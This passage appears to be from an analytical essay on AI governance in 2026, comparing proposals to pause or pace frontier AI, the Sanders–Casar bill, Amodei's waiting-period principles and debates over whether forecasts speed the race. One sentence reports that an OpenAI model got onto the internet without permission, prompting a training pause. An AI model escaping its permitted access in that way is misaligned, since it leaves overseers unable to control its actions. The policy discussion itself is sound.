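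The AI Futures Project wants the pause to be temporary. Under its preferred "Plan A", companies move slowly and build superintelligence around 2040, once they are confident of its alignment (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). The project also describes a "Plan S", which shuts the technology down, but considers it unrealistic. Erdil expected full automation of remote work in the early or middle 2040s, about when Plan A would produce superintelligence. So the forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 want governments to agree on a delay that would give us roughly as much time to prepare as some of their critics think we already have.

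Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would also pause the training and modification of advanced systems until the department had its staff and rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version sets the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations in training. That is about half of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, so the bill would cover all the leading models.

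The pause would last until the government had built the department, which could take years, judging by Europe's experience. The bill also defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in *most* fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, a lower bar than the one in *AI 2027*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when a system had met this definition. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, after elections in which the Democrats did well.

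Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are too large to give up, and companies can build it safely. His company's earlier position was a little different. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), Anthropic thought in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead.

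Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. They think if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model too. Racing would then give China the technology Amodei wants to keep from it. The disagreement with Amodei depends partly on how well AI companies can protect their secrets, and better security would help under either policy.

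Amodei wants to slow companies down rather than pause their work. In his September essay, he proposed having outside evaluators work inside every leading company, coordinating among democratic countries, and then trying to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. On 30 November he added principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Regulators could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait.

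This waiting period matters most when progress is fastest. A 90-day wait makes the cycle a quarter longer if each generation of AI takes a year to produce the next, but four times as long if each takes a month. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and Agent-5 two months later. If Agent-4 had to wait 90 days before starting work on its successor, Agent-5 would arrive in February 2028. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

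Anthropic has adopted a milder version for itself. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is little more than 1% of a ten-year research programme. It is long enough to repair some security holes, of which Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000, but too short to set up a new CERN.

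A larger slowdown would do more. If AI developed at half speed, ten calendar years would contain five years of progress. In the simple model, the ten-year programme's chance of finishing in time would rise from 11% to 33% at a yearly chance of 20%, and from 82% to 90% at 2%. Slowing down is worth much more to people with short timelines, which helps explain why they are the ones asking for it. The calculation assumes that the slowdown doesn't also delay safety research, which it might if researchers need better models to study.

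OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different restraint on the same day as Amodei. They want to limit how far a superintelligence may surpass people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, because even a perfectly aligned machine might be impossible to control if nobody could understand it. Companies would need safeguards ready before crossing each new threshold. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got onto the internet without permission.

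Casar thinks these plans are too weak, and told his followers that "laws are better" than blog posts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports his comment and the view of AI safety experts that Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. The proposal's central thresholds are vague, because Amodei suggests no figures and would let an expert agency set the level of ability at which training must stop until safety catches up.

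Others object to letting companies and governments choose the speed at all. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both. Such an assembly would have more right to decide than a company does. But someone would have to organise it and governments would have to enforce its decision, so it would probably come too late for 2027 unless something else slowed AI first.

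### Plans that work for either date

After METR's November report, Zvi told his readers that a good plan must be workable in the time a 2027 arrival would leave, and that a plan that counts on that date needs a fallback in case arrival takes longer.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about almost everything else, recommend much the same thing. They want policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The table applies this test to the main proposals.

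| Policy | If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2027 or 2028 | If it is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Pause all advanced development | Creates time for work that has barely begun | Delays useful AI, and support may fade before the danger comes |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Slows the feedback loop | Costs little while generations are far apart |
| Research new kinds of AI, as at CERN | Too late without a pause | Has time to succeed |
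| Require outside evaluators and incident reports | Gives earlier warning | Also catches ordinary accidents and misuse |
| Release powerful models openly | Nobody can recall them | Spreads power and helps defenders |

Marcus's research effort and an emergency pause each fail Zvi's test on their own. They do better together, because the pause would hold off an early arrival while the research is done. Outside evaluators pass the test on their own. Banks already work with government supervisors in their offices, as Amodei notes. Countries didn't need to predict the date of the next financial crisis before sending those supervisors in.

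A request by AI company employees also passes. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. They didn't ask it to use those tools yet. One such tool would be a reliable way for a country that stopped a large training run to check that its rival had stopped too, which is difficult now. This would be useful in 2027 or in 2045, and if it takes years to develop, Russell's argument applies to it as well.

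Open models are the hardest case. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to support them cautiously for now and be ready to change course. They fear that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure or bad decision could harm everybody. They also doubt that restrictions can work, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. But changing course later would not remove a dangerous model from the thousands of computers that had downloaded it. A government can end a 90-day waiting period at any time, so it needs less evidence to try one than to allow an open release or impose a permanent ban.

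People can also support the same policy for opposite reasons. A LessWrong critic rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI in *AI is not normal technology* but thinks their policy conclusions may be right. The critic argues that the West must not let its defences fall behind its adversaries' attacks, precisely because AI isn't normal. Such agreement lets a government improve those defences without first settling the argument about dates.

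### Do forecasts of imminent AI speed up the race?

Marcus thinks the forecasts themselves change the future for the worse. He mostly approves of *AI 2027*'s aim of frightening people into action, but thinks the scenario is counterproductive. Companies need investors to believe that AGI is close, he argues, and a frightening story by independent experts amounts to free advertising. Its plot about conflict between the United States and China also gives hawks in both countries a reason to fund faster development. He adds that short deadlines encourage short-term measures, such as export controls on chips, instead of long-term research.

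When Kokotajlo later pushed back his dates, Marcus went further and wrote that the United States had built its national policy, and was rebuilding its economy, around a myth. His evidence was that Vice President Vance said he had read the scenario, that its arguments had appeared in Washington's talking points, and that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry about the postponement.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a broader complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He thinks talk of an inevitable superintelligence gives authority to the companies building it, because if only they understand the danger, only they can protect us from it, and ordinary rules look petty. Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose employers use software to time their movements. He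 says forecasters keep placing AGI five to twenty years away, which is close enough to justify huge investments and far enough away to put off accountability.

In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball made a similar argument in Prospect, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Ball was struck by how readily journalists assumed that the people who make AI know best what it will do. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that regulators will design rules for a "future fantasy" and give up on the technology that already exists.

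Marcus, O'Sullivan and Ball describe plausible motives but give no data on how much any forecast changed an investment or a law. *AI 2027* may have strengthened support for chip export controls and AI investment, but it didn't start either. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI before the scenario came out in April 2025. Investors in 2026 also had a more ordinary reason to fund AI, since Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

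It is hard to tell from Anthropic's share price whether warnings about AI are good for business. The company held the largest initial public offering ever in November 2026. Two weeks later, Amodei asked for government powers to halt AI development, and the shares rose more than 10% that day. The Business Times describes the rise as a rebound from a fall the week before, and one day's trading can't show why people bought.

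O'Sullivan's point about the moving window also fits some forecasts better than others. A company that promises AGI in fifteen years can ask for money now and postpone the difficult questions. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman researcher in 2027, which leaves no time to postpone them, and they use the prediction to demand that companies stop.

In September 2026, leaders at the United Nations called for AI to develop at a more careful pace. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology, but said the situation needed practical solutions. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause and a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Sanders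 cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

These calls show that believing AI is close can lead people to demand restraint, but not that it produces more restraint than speed. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, the accord that American AI companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary, and the companies' own delays were short.

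The same belief can push one person in both directions. Amodei joined the field because he expected AI to become very powerful, and helped found Anthropic to show that others could build it carefully. He hopes that competitors will copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top", and admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as safety. Amodei's career is better evidence than the share price that expecting powerful AI can lead someone to build it. But he joined the field in 2014, so his decision isn't evidence about the effect of a scenario published in 2025.

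Researchers could measure that effect by showing different forecasts to similar groups of officials or investors and comparing their decisions. The effect would be harder to isolate by comparing real decisions before and after a famous forecast, because forecasts usually change when AI does. A senator who called for a pause in November 2026 might have been reacting to the AI Futures Project, to METR's report, to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, or to voters.

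Forecasts may also affect people less than either side supposes. Wennerberg reports that few people outside a small community take the warnings very seriously, and he blames the calm tone of safety researchers. He thinks most people who expected a large chance of human extinction next year would be frantic, so when researchers publish careful charts about it, others doubt that they mean it. This is his impression, for which he cites no survey, and it is hard to reconcile with the reaction to Coxon's resignation.

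### What if the long timelines are wrong?

Forecasts that superintelligence is far off could do damage too. Marcus introduced his article on the postponement by telling readers that they could "rest more easily". He still wants people to prepare, but a busy official might remember only the reassurance. In his slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks with the words "we have work to do but we're on track". That depends on the deadline, since a government on track to be ready by 2045 could be far too late if superintelligence arrives in 2028.

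Preparing too late for superintelligence could do more harm than preparing too early. If a country prepares for 2028 and superintelligence arrives in 2050, it will have delayed some useful products, perhaps including medicines, and restricted some companies unnecessarily. But it may not get another chance if it prepares for 2050 and superintelligence arrives in 2028. This is a good reason to take some precautions, but it can't justify every restriction, because anyone can make an unlikely danger sound important by making it terrible enough. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that putting powerful AI in very few hands is itself dangerous.

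A false alarm would also make later warnings less believable. If governments impose a severe pause because of forecasts for 2027 and the year passes quietly, the same experts may struggle to get a hearing in 2035, when they might be right. Krishnan's anger at a postponement of a few years suggests that this could happen, though he is only one official. Forecasters can reduce the danger by stating their odds. Someone who gave a 40% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 hasn't been proved wrong if none appears, although listeners don't always remember the odds.

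The evidence that long timelines cause complacency is no better than Marcus's evidence that short ones cause a race. The American government did resist strict rules in 2026, when Executive Order 14409 ruled out compulsory licences for new models, as The Standard reports. But the administration gave innovation and the burden of regulation as its reasons, and officials can hold those views whether they expect superintelligence in 2028, in 2050 or never.
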